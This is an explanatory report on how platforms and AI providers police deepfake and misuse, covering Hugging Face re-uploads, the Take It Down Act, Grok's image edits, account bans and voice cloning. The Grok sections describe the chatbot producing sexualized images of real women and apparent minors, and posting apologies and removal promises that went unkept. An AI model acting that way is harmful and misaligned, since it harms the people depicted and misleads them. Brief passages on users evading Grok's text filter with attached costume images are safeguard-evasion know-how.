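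### The copies on Hugging Face

Civitai gave uploaders a short period to retrieve their models before deletion. Users had begun organizing an archive earlier in May, when they saw the restrictions coming, and used the extra time to save more models. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face.

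The uploaders had given the files names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would not have found them. The archivists built an index outside Hugging Face that recorded whom each file depicted. The reporter traced the files with the help of two researchers at the University of Zurich, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, who had collected data from Civitai before the ban. Their list of deleted models included each file's hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that is the same for every exact copy, whatever its name.

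Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. The reporter thought its content policy did not explicitly ban models of real people, although Hawkins and colleagues had quoted a clause from it requiring the consent of anyone represented. Hugging Face may have changed the wording in between. The policy did clearly forbid sexual content made without consent, and many of the models had no obvious purpose other than making it.

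More than a week later the models were still online, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Some had explicit file names, and at least one was for making sexual images of an actress with a teenage-looking likeness. Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had reviewed. By July 24 the company had removed only some of them, and it had not banned the few users who had uploaded most of the models. A brief further search found many more models from the same accounts. A spokesperson said the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines and asked people to report it.

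Hugging Face therefore acted on specific complaints and, as far as is publicly known, did little else. It could have found every exact copy, whatever its name, by comparing the hashes of its files with the Zurich list. An uploader can defeat this check by altering the file slightly, but these users had relied on vague names, so the check would probably have caught many of them the first time. Hugging Face could also have closed a handful of accounts.

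### The Take It Down Act

The act that Civitai cited has two parts. The first makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. For a fake image of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person is identifiable, the image isn't a matter of public concern, and the publisher intended or caused harm, according to Hackread's *Feds Seize CFAKE and SOCFAKE Over Explicit Deepfakes of Famous Women*.

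The second part applies to websites and apps that let users post content. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a platform must give people a way to report such images. It must remove the image and any duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request. A platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation.

Neither part of the act clearly covers a deepfake model. The model can produce an intimate image but isn't one itself, so the act did not require Hugging Face to remove the re-uploaded files. A woman shown in an explicit example picture beside the download button could demand that the picture be removed, but the model file could stay up. The act also doesn't cover a person who makes pictures on his own computer and shows them to nobody.

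Prosecutors have used the act's criminal provisions several times. In April 2026 James Strahler, a 37-year-old Ohio man, became the first person convicted under the act, according to The Washington Times (2026). He pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and an offense involving obscene images of children. He had used AI to harass at least six women, Court Watch reports. In May federal agents arrested two people accused of creating and distributing deepfake pornography, according to the Justice Department. In June the government seized two domains that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*.

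The platforms' duties began on May 19, 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces them, had already written to large companies including Meta, Reddit and X. Fox LA's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026) lists 15 recipients, not including Civitai or Hugging Face. On the first day of enforcement, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or have no process for receiving them.

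The next day the FTC warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which generate a naked picture from a photograph of a clothed person. It told the companies that they appeared to be covered platforms and had failed to comply. This is an ambitious reading of the law, because a site that generates a picture for one customer isn't obviously a forum for user content. A company could contest the point in court. Even if the FTC is right, the companies would only have to remove images on request, not close their tools.

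In September 2026 the FTC was still inviting complaints about platforms (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). There is no known lawsuit or fine against a platform under the Take It Down Act. The known penalties so far have been against people who publish images, though the complaint process may need more time.

Minnesota has gone further with a law against nudification technology itself, which the AI company xAI sued to block in July 2026. Masnick (2026), who has no sympathy for such apps, argues that the law is far too broad and clearly violates the First Amendment. A law against a tool is harder to write than one against publishing an image, because the same image editor can put a swimsuit on a stranger or on a consenting model.

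### What happened after MrDeepfakes closed

The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on April 28, 2025, and the president had already said he would sign it. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known websites for sexual deepfakes, shut down permanently, saying that a critical service provider had withdrawn. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, of Princeton University, studied whether these two events reduced the sharing of deepfakes elsewhere. They treated the events as a single shock because the two happened too close together to separate their effects.

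They counted weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. On 4chan, they followed a board where people ask others for sexual material. They didn't name the other two sites, to avoid sending them visitors. Website A is a large forum with a section for deepfakes of sufficiently famous people. Website B is an image-sharing site where users tag their own posts with labels such as "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities".

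Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used a method called synthetic control, because a site may grow or shrink for unrelated reasons, which would make a simple count before and after April misleading. For each deepfake section, they looked for a weighted average of the same site's other pornographic sections that had closely matched the deepfake section's activity before the shock. The weights could not be negative and had to add up to 1. The researchers then used the same average to predict what the deepfake section would have done without the shock.

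Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best match for the deepfake section is 60 percent of section X plus 40 percent of section Y. If X has 1,000 posts in a week in June and Y has 500, the prediction for the deepfake section is 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 500 = 800 posts. If users actually post 1,500 times there that week, the gap is 700.

A gap between the predicted and actual values could arise by chance. To check, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as though it were the deepfake section. For every section, they squared the weekly gaps, then divided the average squared gap after the shock by the average before it. If the deepfake section has the highest ratio of the 27 sections, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 27, or 0.037.

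| Section | Average weekly gap after the shock | Rank of its ratio | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, requests | +3,294 posts | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 posts | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | +111 newly active contributors | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 posts | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +11 newly active contributors | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
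| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 posts | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 posts | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |

The gaps on 4chan and Website A are large. Website A's deepfake section had roughly 1,500 posts a week over the whole period, and 737 is about half of that. The 4chan board isn't limited to deepfakes, but in a random sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86.1 percent asked for sexual deepfakes. Requesters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

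These results are good evidence that sharing on the three sites did not collapse. They are much weaker evidence that the shock caused the increase, although Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro sometimes write as if it did. Each site has its own problem:

- **Website A** began to diverge from the prediction in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users anticipated the law, or that they were reacting to Britain's Online Safety Act, which had a compliance deadline on March 16. When they moved the start date back to that deadline, the gap was similar, at 763 posts a week.
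- **4chan** was offline from April 14 to 25, just before the vote. The comparison boards went down too, but they may have recovered at a different speed. And with only ten boards to compare, the result could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05 however large the gap was.
- **Website B** uses the "AI-generated" label for any such picture, including pictures of people who don't exist. Users may also have stopped choosing "Celebrities" once that label seemed risky.

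A more general problem is that image generators kept getting better and easier to use during 2025. That would have increased posting in the deepfake sections but not in the comparison sections for ordinary pornography, so a gap would have appeared even if MrDeepfakes had stayed open and Congress had done nothing.

The size of the increase also suggests that much of it was new activity. An earlier study counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes in its roughly seven years, or about 130 a week. Even if all of that activity had moved to Website A, it would explain less than a fifth of the gap there. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe the result as both displacement and net growth, and net growth seems to fit the numbers better. However, MrDeepfakes may have been busier in its last months, and they did not track whether its users moved to the other sites.

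The data also end in September 2025, before the first conviction and eight months before platforms had to remove anything. The study therefore tested whether people reacted to the prospect of enforcement. Website A doesn't appear to honor any removal requests, and its hosting records point to Belize, so its users may have been right to expect little enforcement. On 4chan, posts disappear within days, often before a request could take effect. Website B seems to comply with removal requests, so the FTC's new powers may have more effect there.

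### Determined users and casual ones

MrDeepfakes itself opened as a replacement for Reddit's main deepfake forum, a week after Reddit banned it, and lasted about seven years. As with the DeepNude copies and the re-uploads to Hugging Face, people moved a forbidden tool or community within days or weeks, so a host that deletes something popular should expect it to reappear elsewhere.

But the ban made these models harder to find. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and 404 Media found about a tenth as many on Hugging Face, though others may have survived on private computers or on sites nobody searched. Before the ban, a visitor could type an actress's name into a popular website and download a model with example pictures and instructions. Afterwards, the visitor had to know that an archive existed and find its index. 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper the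 making of non-consensual pornography, "at least temporarily". The online piracy study that Kamachee and colleagues cite is consistent with that expectation.

The studies of displacement can't rule this out, because they mostly measured committed users, who will put up with some inconvenience. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that research on bans from other online communities is mixed. Some bans reduced activity on the original site, while others moved people to less visible places.

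Requests for deepfakes on 4chan are the closest thing to evidence about casual users, since people who ask a stranger for a deepfake usually can't or won't make one themselves. Those requests increased, which is evidence against the view that added effort discourages people, though not decisive evidence. Civitai's ban took effect in the same weeks, and some of these requesters may previously have downloaded a model or paid for a bounty there. If so, the ban did make deepfakes harder to get, and these users found another way.

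The benefit also depends on who the victim is. Nearly all of Civitai's deepfake models depicted women with some public profile, and those women probably gained the most from the ban. The ban does little for the former classmate in the earlier example, because nobody had uploaded a model of her. The man who wants pictures of her can still train his own model, use a nudify site or ask on a forum.

Takedowns probably reduce casual use of models of famous women, but there is little sign that they reduce the activity of committed users. The claim about casual use is a guess, but it could be tested. Civitai's "Celebrity" models averaged about 570,000 downloads a month up to the end of 2024. Hugging Face publishes monthly downloads for its models, so a researcher with the Zurich list could add up the downloads of the re-uploaded copies and compare the total with Civitai's figure. Nobody has published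 such a count.

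## Grok's image editing and the gap between terms and safeguards

Elon Musk's company xAI had far more control over its chatbot, Grok, than Civitai or Stability AI had over the models people downloaded. In late 2025 xAI owned the social network X. It ran Grok's image generator itself and published many of the pictures through Grok's own account on X, so it could check every request and every picture before anyone saw it.

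### What the terms forbade

xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force since January 2 of that year, forbade users to depict people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner", violate anyone's privacy or sexualize children. Penalties went up to closing the account. The rule on children was clear. The rule on adults left room for argument, because a picture of a stranger in a bikini can humiliate her without obviously being pornographic.

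xAI built few of these limits into the tool. In August 2025 it introduced "Spicy Mode", which let users of Grok's website generate adult content, including full nudity, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). On X, a user could reply to anybody's photo with "put her in a bikini", and Grok's account would post the altered picture in the same thread. Common Sense Media (2026) dates sexual deepfakes made this way to the summer of 2025, months before they made headlines.

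*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains why this was worse than an ordinary nudify site. Someone who wanted to humiliate a woman used to have to find a tool, obtain her photo, generate the picture in private and publish it somewhere else. On X, they could do all of this with one public reply, usually under her own post.

### Counting the pictures

The requests grew through December and rose sharply after December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

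Researchers and reporters used different methods to estimate how many of the images were sexual. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, collected 20,000 images without filtering them by content. It used a Google vision model to record the apparent age and clothing of anyone shown, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analyzed one day of posts for a Bloomberg report, which The Star reprinted as *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). Conger and her colleagues at the New York Times used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then reviewed a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk had sued over earlier research on X, drew a random sample from 4.6 million images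 and classified it with the help of AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026).

| Count | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | Dec. 25 to Jan. 1 | 20,000 | 53% showed someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini |
| Oh | 24 hours, Jan. 5 to 6 | One day's posts | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour |
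| Conger and colleagues | Jan. 1 to 7 | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualized images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| CCDH | Dec. 29 to Jan. 8 | 20,000 | 65% were sexualized, or about 3 million over 11 days |

None of these counts measures consent. CCDH included anyone in swimwear, which would cover Musk's picture of himself. But Bouchaud found that 97.5 percent of the replies that called on Grok, for any purpose, came from someone other than the original poster, so most of the women in these pictures had probably not asked for them.

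Oh's hourly figure, which is the one most often repeated, may well be too low. She classed 85 percent of the images as sexualized, which implies a total of fewer than 8,000 images an hour, while the New York Times total works out to about 20,000 an hour. Unless she picked a quiet day, she missed many posts. Even so, her figure is far higher than the average of 79 an hour she found for the other five leading sites.

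The numbers for children are less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a generated face adds more. About 400 of Bouchaud's images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, and a manual review found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire. Some images in the sample showed children under five.

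### A warning, a paywall and a block

On December 28, Grok's account posted an apology for sexualized pictures of two young girls. The chatbot generated it, so it isn't evidence that anyone at xAI had decided to act. Women who complained to Grok in their own threads often got a similar apology and a promise to remove the picture, but many of the pictures stayed up.

On January 3, Musk wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Oh's count of 6,700 an hour came two days later, so the threat had no visible effect. Maddie, a 23-year-old student, found that two strangers had used Grok to undress her in a photo taken at a bar. She and her friends reported the images and got no answer. When she reported another post by one of the users, X replied that it had found no violation of its rules. X has said that it permanently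 suspends accounts over illegal content, but no count or named case of a suspension over Grok images has come to light.

On January 8 or 9 (accounts differ by a day), X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. The number of images dropped considerably, and the share made by verified users rose from 22 percent to virtually all. AI Forensics objected that X had put a price on the capability instead of removing it. Payment gives a company a better idea of who is making a request, but X isn't known to have used that information against anyone. Free users could still generate images on Grok's separate website and app.

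On January 14 xAI announced measures to stop Grok's account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". These applied to paying subscribers too, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that the ban on altering photographs this way was worldwide, but that the company blocked the generation of new pictures of this kind only for users in places where they were illegal.

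### What still got through

AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 percent by January 13 and 14. The company announced its block only on the 14th, so it had probably begun filtering earlier, though the paywall may also have driven away many of the people making such requests.

The filter was narrow at first. A week after the announcement, Grok ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The company had not extended the block to Grok's website and app, where users could still make sexual content in private. AI Forensics analyzed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, and some showed people who might be minors.

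The best later evidence comes from Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, who sampled about 60,000 public Grok conversations a day from February 19 to March 27, 2026. In total, 50,041 of the sampled conversations included a Grok image they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 in which a user had asked for a sexualized picture of a real person and apparently got one. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05 percent of the 50,041. The share falls to 2.94 percent without the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

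This rate isn't directly comparable to the 53 percent from December, because Bouchaud counted clothing and the Delft team counted explicit requests that Grok had fulfilled. But the drop is too large for the difference in method to explain all of it. The misuse still continued throughout the five weeks, and the rate exceeded 6 percent on one day.

Users had also adapted. Only 5.2 percent of the confirmed cases involved a request for swimwear, probably because the filter caught most of those. More than half involved some other sexualized outfit, such as a bunny suit or latex. In 28.4 percent, the user asked for a specific costume, typically by attaching a picture of it and asking Grok to put it on the woman. A filter that checks only the text would not catch such a request.

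The same data suggest that X did little about repeat offenders. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, or about 34 each, and the sample probably included only part of what they did. All of these requests were public, so X could have found the nine accounts at least as easily as three researchers in Delft did.

In June, sexualized deepfakes of famous women were still available on Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

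### Musk's explanation

On the day of the block, Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. He said Grok generates images only when users ask, that it refuses illegal requests, and that adversarial prompts might occasionally produce something unexpected, which the company would fix.

Hardly any of the known requests from December were adversarial prompts, which users design to get around a model's safeguards. AI Forensics found that users got these pictures with simple, direct instructions, so the company can't blame a bypass. In one case, a teenager had posted a photo of herself and asked for a harmless edit. Other users replied with openly sexual requests, and Grok produced those pictures as well.

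Musk's statement covers only naked minors. The pictures of children that Bouchaud describes mostly show them in bikinis or transparent clothing, so they don't clearly contradict it. But xAI's own policy banned sexualizing children, whether or not they were naked. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) also cites reports of photorealistic images of children in sexual activity. If those reports are accurate, Musk's statement was wrong in substance.

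His explanation better fits the period after the block, when some users were choosing substitute words and combining images to get past a filter. Even so, many requests in the Delft sample were blunt, such as asking Grok to open a woman's shirt or make her dress transparent.

### The investigations

Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the block but kept the case open. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment providers, advertisers or internet providers to cut off a site.

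Nine months later, Ofcom had reached no finding. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on October 14, X had let some unverified accounts reach age-restricted pornography under certain conditions. This fault was not directly connected to the reports about Grok. X fixed it, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from pornography. The investigation now concentrates on illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and Ofcom hoped to publish another update before the end of the year. Ofcom's powers are also limited because the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, offers search or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

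The European Commission also reacted early. On January 5, a spokesperson said, "This is not spicy. This is illegal." Three days later the Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. That month it also opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. AI Forensics points out that the act applied to X but not to Grok's own website and apps, where the company had left sexual content available. No decision was publicly known by early December.

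California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on January 14. Two days later he ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing the images and gave it five days to report what it was doing. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that in mid-February Bonta was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped. He said that xAI still allowed some sexualized content for subscribers, and that stopping would not excuse what the company had already done. California isn't known to have sued, but Barmann's *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon did in November. SpaceX is a defendant because it bought xAI in February.

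Canada's privacy commissioner moved faster and found in June that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.

### What xAI could have prevented

xAI could have refused the plain requests from the start. When Bloomberg tested ChatGPT in early January, it declined to change real people's clothing into sexualized attire. xAI's own filter removed most of the bikini pictures within about two weeks of the surge, so the delay was not due to an unsolved technical problem.

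X could also have let users edit only their own pictures, or required the poster's permission, because it knows who posted a photo and who is asking to change it. A company without a social network lacks that option. This restriction would have stopped harassers from altering a stranger's selfie with a one-line reply, though they could still have saved the photo and uploaded it again. The restriction would also have blocked many harmless jokes.

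No filter would have caught everything. Three of the Delft researchers labeled the same 200 conversations and sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person. Some of the remaining 3 percent are cases like these, which a careful company would also sometimes get wrong.

The timing suggests that outside pressure produced the January limits. People had misused Grok in this way since the summer, but the paywall came only after French prosecutors, Ofcom and the Commission had stepped in. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by January 12, and xAI's wider block followed two days later. Both countries restored access within weeks, after the company added safeguards. xAI may already have been working on a filter, but the location-based restriction looks more like an attempt to limit legal exposure than a decision that the pictures were wrong.

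The written rule changed last. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), the successor to xAI's, expressly forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons", along with adversarial prompting. This version took effect on August 14, though ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026) found the nudifying clause in a copy from July 12. That same month xAI filed its suit against Minnesota's nudification law. A company can reasonably ban a practice and oppose a badly drafted law against it, but without such a law, women in Minnesota depend more on the company to enforce its own ban.

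## Account bans and restricted access for hosted models

xAI took months to filter requests that its own policy forbade. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also run their models on their own servers, but they employ investigators to look for misuse and regularly publish what they find. Almost everything the public knows about this work comes from the two companies themselves.

### From staged release to open sign-up

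OpenAI's early restrictions limited who could get its models. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write realistic paragraphs, but released only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news. This staged release gave the company time to study the risks of each version before publishing a bigger one, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI published the full model that November, after which it had no control over who used GPT-2. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, and it acknowledged that motivated people could build such models without its help. With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights private and admitted only approved applicants, who had to describe their background and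 their reasons for wanting access, according to Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*. Tens of thousands of people joined the waiting list. OpenAI dropped the list in November 2021, crediting better safeguards, but developers in some countries, including Cuba, Iran and Russia, still couldn't sign up, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021).

### From a flagged message to a closed account

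When anyone in a supported country can sign up, a provider has to find misuse after it starts. Anthropic asks only some users to prove who they are, for instance if they want certain capabilities or their account seems to be reselling access or operating from a country Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that the user photographs a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, holds the pictures. If an account suspected of reselling access or operating from an unsupported country fails the check, Anthropic bans it.

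An identity check makes it harder to come back after a ban, but it doesn't show what a person intends to do. Criminals also get past such checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers eight months of investigations, describes a group that had automated the opening of verified accounts on other companies' exchanges and marketplaces. Ansari notes that identity rules for cloud computing were designed for a few large customers with long-running jobs, whereas a model provider receives huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software.

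OpenAI looks for violations mostly with automated classifiers. It also compares uploads with known illegal files and uses reasoning models to judge content. OpenAI says that when these systems flag a conversation, trained reviewers read it in context and consider any pattern in the user's earlier behavior.

An example with invented numbers shows why people have to review the flags. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day and 1,000 of them break its rules. A classifier flags 90 percent of those, and it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the conversations that follow the rules. It produces 900 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. If the provider banned people automatically, most of those it banned would be innocent. It could make the classifier less sensitive, but then it would miss more real violations.

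OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company restricts customers that build on its models through its programming interface. A classifier sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If they continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the customer's access to the model. The warning gives a business about a week to find the user who caused the problem, or to prepare for the cutoff if the business itself is dishonest.

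Developers sometimes learn of misuse from other companies. OpenAI began investigating a scam network in Cambodia after a tip from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The network's members used ChatGPT to pose as romantic partners, investment experts and police officers. OpenAI could see the messages they drafted, but WhatsApp was better placed to see who received them.

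### Eleven million bans

Anthropic publishes its total number of bans. The table combines figures from the 2025 and July 2026 editions of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* page. The figures for the months between come from *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on a site for developers, which quotes them from the company.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
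|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold in the last half-year. The company doesn't break the total down by reason. The total covers much more than dangerous requests, since Anthropic also bans people who are under 18 or sign up from an unsupported country. One person can also hold hundreds of accounts. The increase could reflect more misuse, better detection or a large number of fake accounts.

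The number of bans for serious misuse that Anthropic has studied closely is much smaller. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It left out banned accounts that it knew too little about to assess the attackers' techniques.

OpenAI's public reports describe networks of accounts. The company disrupted and reported more than 40 of these networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI's main description of how it enforces its rules doesn't give a total number of accounts, so readers can't compare the two companies' totals.

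### Two users and what they did next

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a plan that included negative comments from fake accounts, complaints to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents, and accusations that Takaichi leaned to the far right. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user did not reply.

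At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the operation, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's investigators found one of the hashtags named in the report on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv. They eventually banned the account. In other reports, the user mentioned experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen models that the teams ran on their own machines, so no provider could refuse their requests.

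The refusal therefore didn't stop the operation, though it may have made it less effective. Most of the posts on X had no engagement, and the most viewed picture on Pixiv had 108 views. The user estimated that social media companies removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. Those companies probably did more to limit the operation than OpenAI did. OpenAI learned that the operation had gone ahead because the user's account still worked after the refusal. In other requests, the user described the wider program and claimed that 300 people worked on it in one province.

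In the other case, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in British Columbia, in June 2025. Reviewers decided that the account had broken the usage policy and banned it. They also considered telling the police but, according to a letter to the Canadian government from an OpenAI vice president (O'Leary, 2026), saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which was the company's threshold. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge and then herself.

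OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return. But AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the company learned of Van Rootselaar's second account only after the police released her name. O'Leary's letter doesn't say what she used the second account for, so it is impossible to tell whether ChatGPT contributed to the attack or whether the ban had any effect on her.

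OpenAI had enforced its rule against violence by banning the account in June, but the ban did not prevent the attack. The company later loosened its criteria for contacting the police, because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a weapon or a date. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June account under the new criteria. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called this "cold comfort" for the families. A report might not have prevented the attack either, since the police had already dealt with Van Rootselaar over her mental health. Under the looser criteria, police will also visit people who were writing a thriller or venting their anger, and OpenAI hasn't published how many such reports it makes.

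### What the misuse reports leave out

Neither company publishes an estimate of how much misuse it misses. Their reports describe only what investigators found, and Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. The reports describe the methods of a Russian espionage group in detail but contain almost no information about how often ordinary harassers succeed.

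A provider could estimate the share of violations its automated systems miss by having people review a random sample of conversations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reviewers read 100,000 conversations and find 20 violations, 15 of which the systems had flagged. The systems would have missed a quarter of the violations in the sample, but with so few violations, the true share missed could be anywhere from about 9 to 49 percent. Narrowing that range would require reading millions of private conversations. The Delft researchers could sample Grok's output because it was public, but only OpenAI and Anthropic can sample conversations with ChatGPT and Claude, and their users may reasonably not want them to.

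The reports also contain little information about how long misuse lasts before anyone notices, but two cases in Anthropic's suggest that detection can take weeks. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties worked for a month through access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and an extortion group used another company's stolen key for about three weeks.

A third gap is what happens to people after a ban. Sometimes they return. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a probable Russian influence operation that came back and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video model. A provider learns that a banned user has moved to another company's model only if the user comes back or another company shares what it knows.

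### Voice cloning and consent

Companies that sell cloned voices need to know whether the person in the recording has agreed to the cloning, which is easier to determine than whether a user is planning violence.

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote. The security company Pindrop traced the audio to software from ElevenLabs, a leading seller of synthetic voices. Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the account responsible within a week, but the primary was already over, so the suspension could only prevent further calls.

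The government imposed the serious penalties. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant who ordered the calls, $6 million for disguising where they came from. This would have been the same offense if a human impressionist had recorded the calls. Lingo Telecom, which carried them, agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

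A consent check would have applied earlier, before the voice was cloned. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, assessed six voice cloning companies. Four, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify, let testers clone a voice from a recording once they ticked a box confirming that they had the right to do so. PimEyes relies on the same kind of promise. Descript required a spoken statement of consent. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers found a way around this.

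A company can make such a check fairly strong by asking the speaker to read a randomly chosen sentence aloud and comparing that voice with the sample. This would inconvenience some people with good reasons, such as patients who have lost the ability to speak and want to restore their voice from old recordings. The company could review those requests by hand, since there would be far fewer of them.

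### Rival models and excluded countries

OpenAI and Anthropic also forbid customers from using their models' output to train competing models. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models because it is much cheaper than training a strong model from scratch. Henderson and Lemley expect some courts to reject the ban, so the companies rely mainly on closing accounts.

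Both companies refuse to serve China, so any use of their models by a Chinese developer is a breach, whether or not it trains anything. Users in China still gain access by hiding their location or buying access from intermediaries. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups that did so to write posts criticizing American data centers and tariffs.

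Anthropic's September report attributes large distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories and measures them in exchanges, each made up of a request and Claude's answer. The daily averages below are calculated from the report's totals and assume that "between May and July" covers all 92 days of those three months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | 1.6 million |
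| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | 20,000 |

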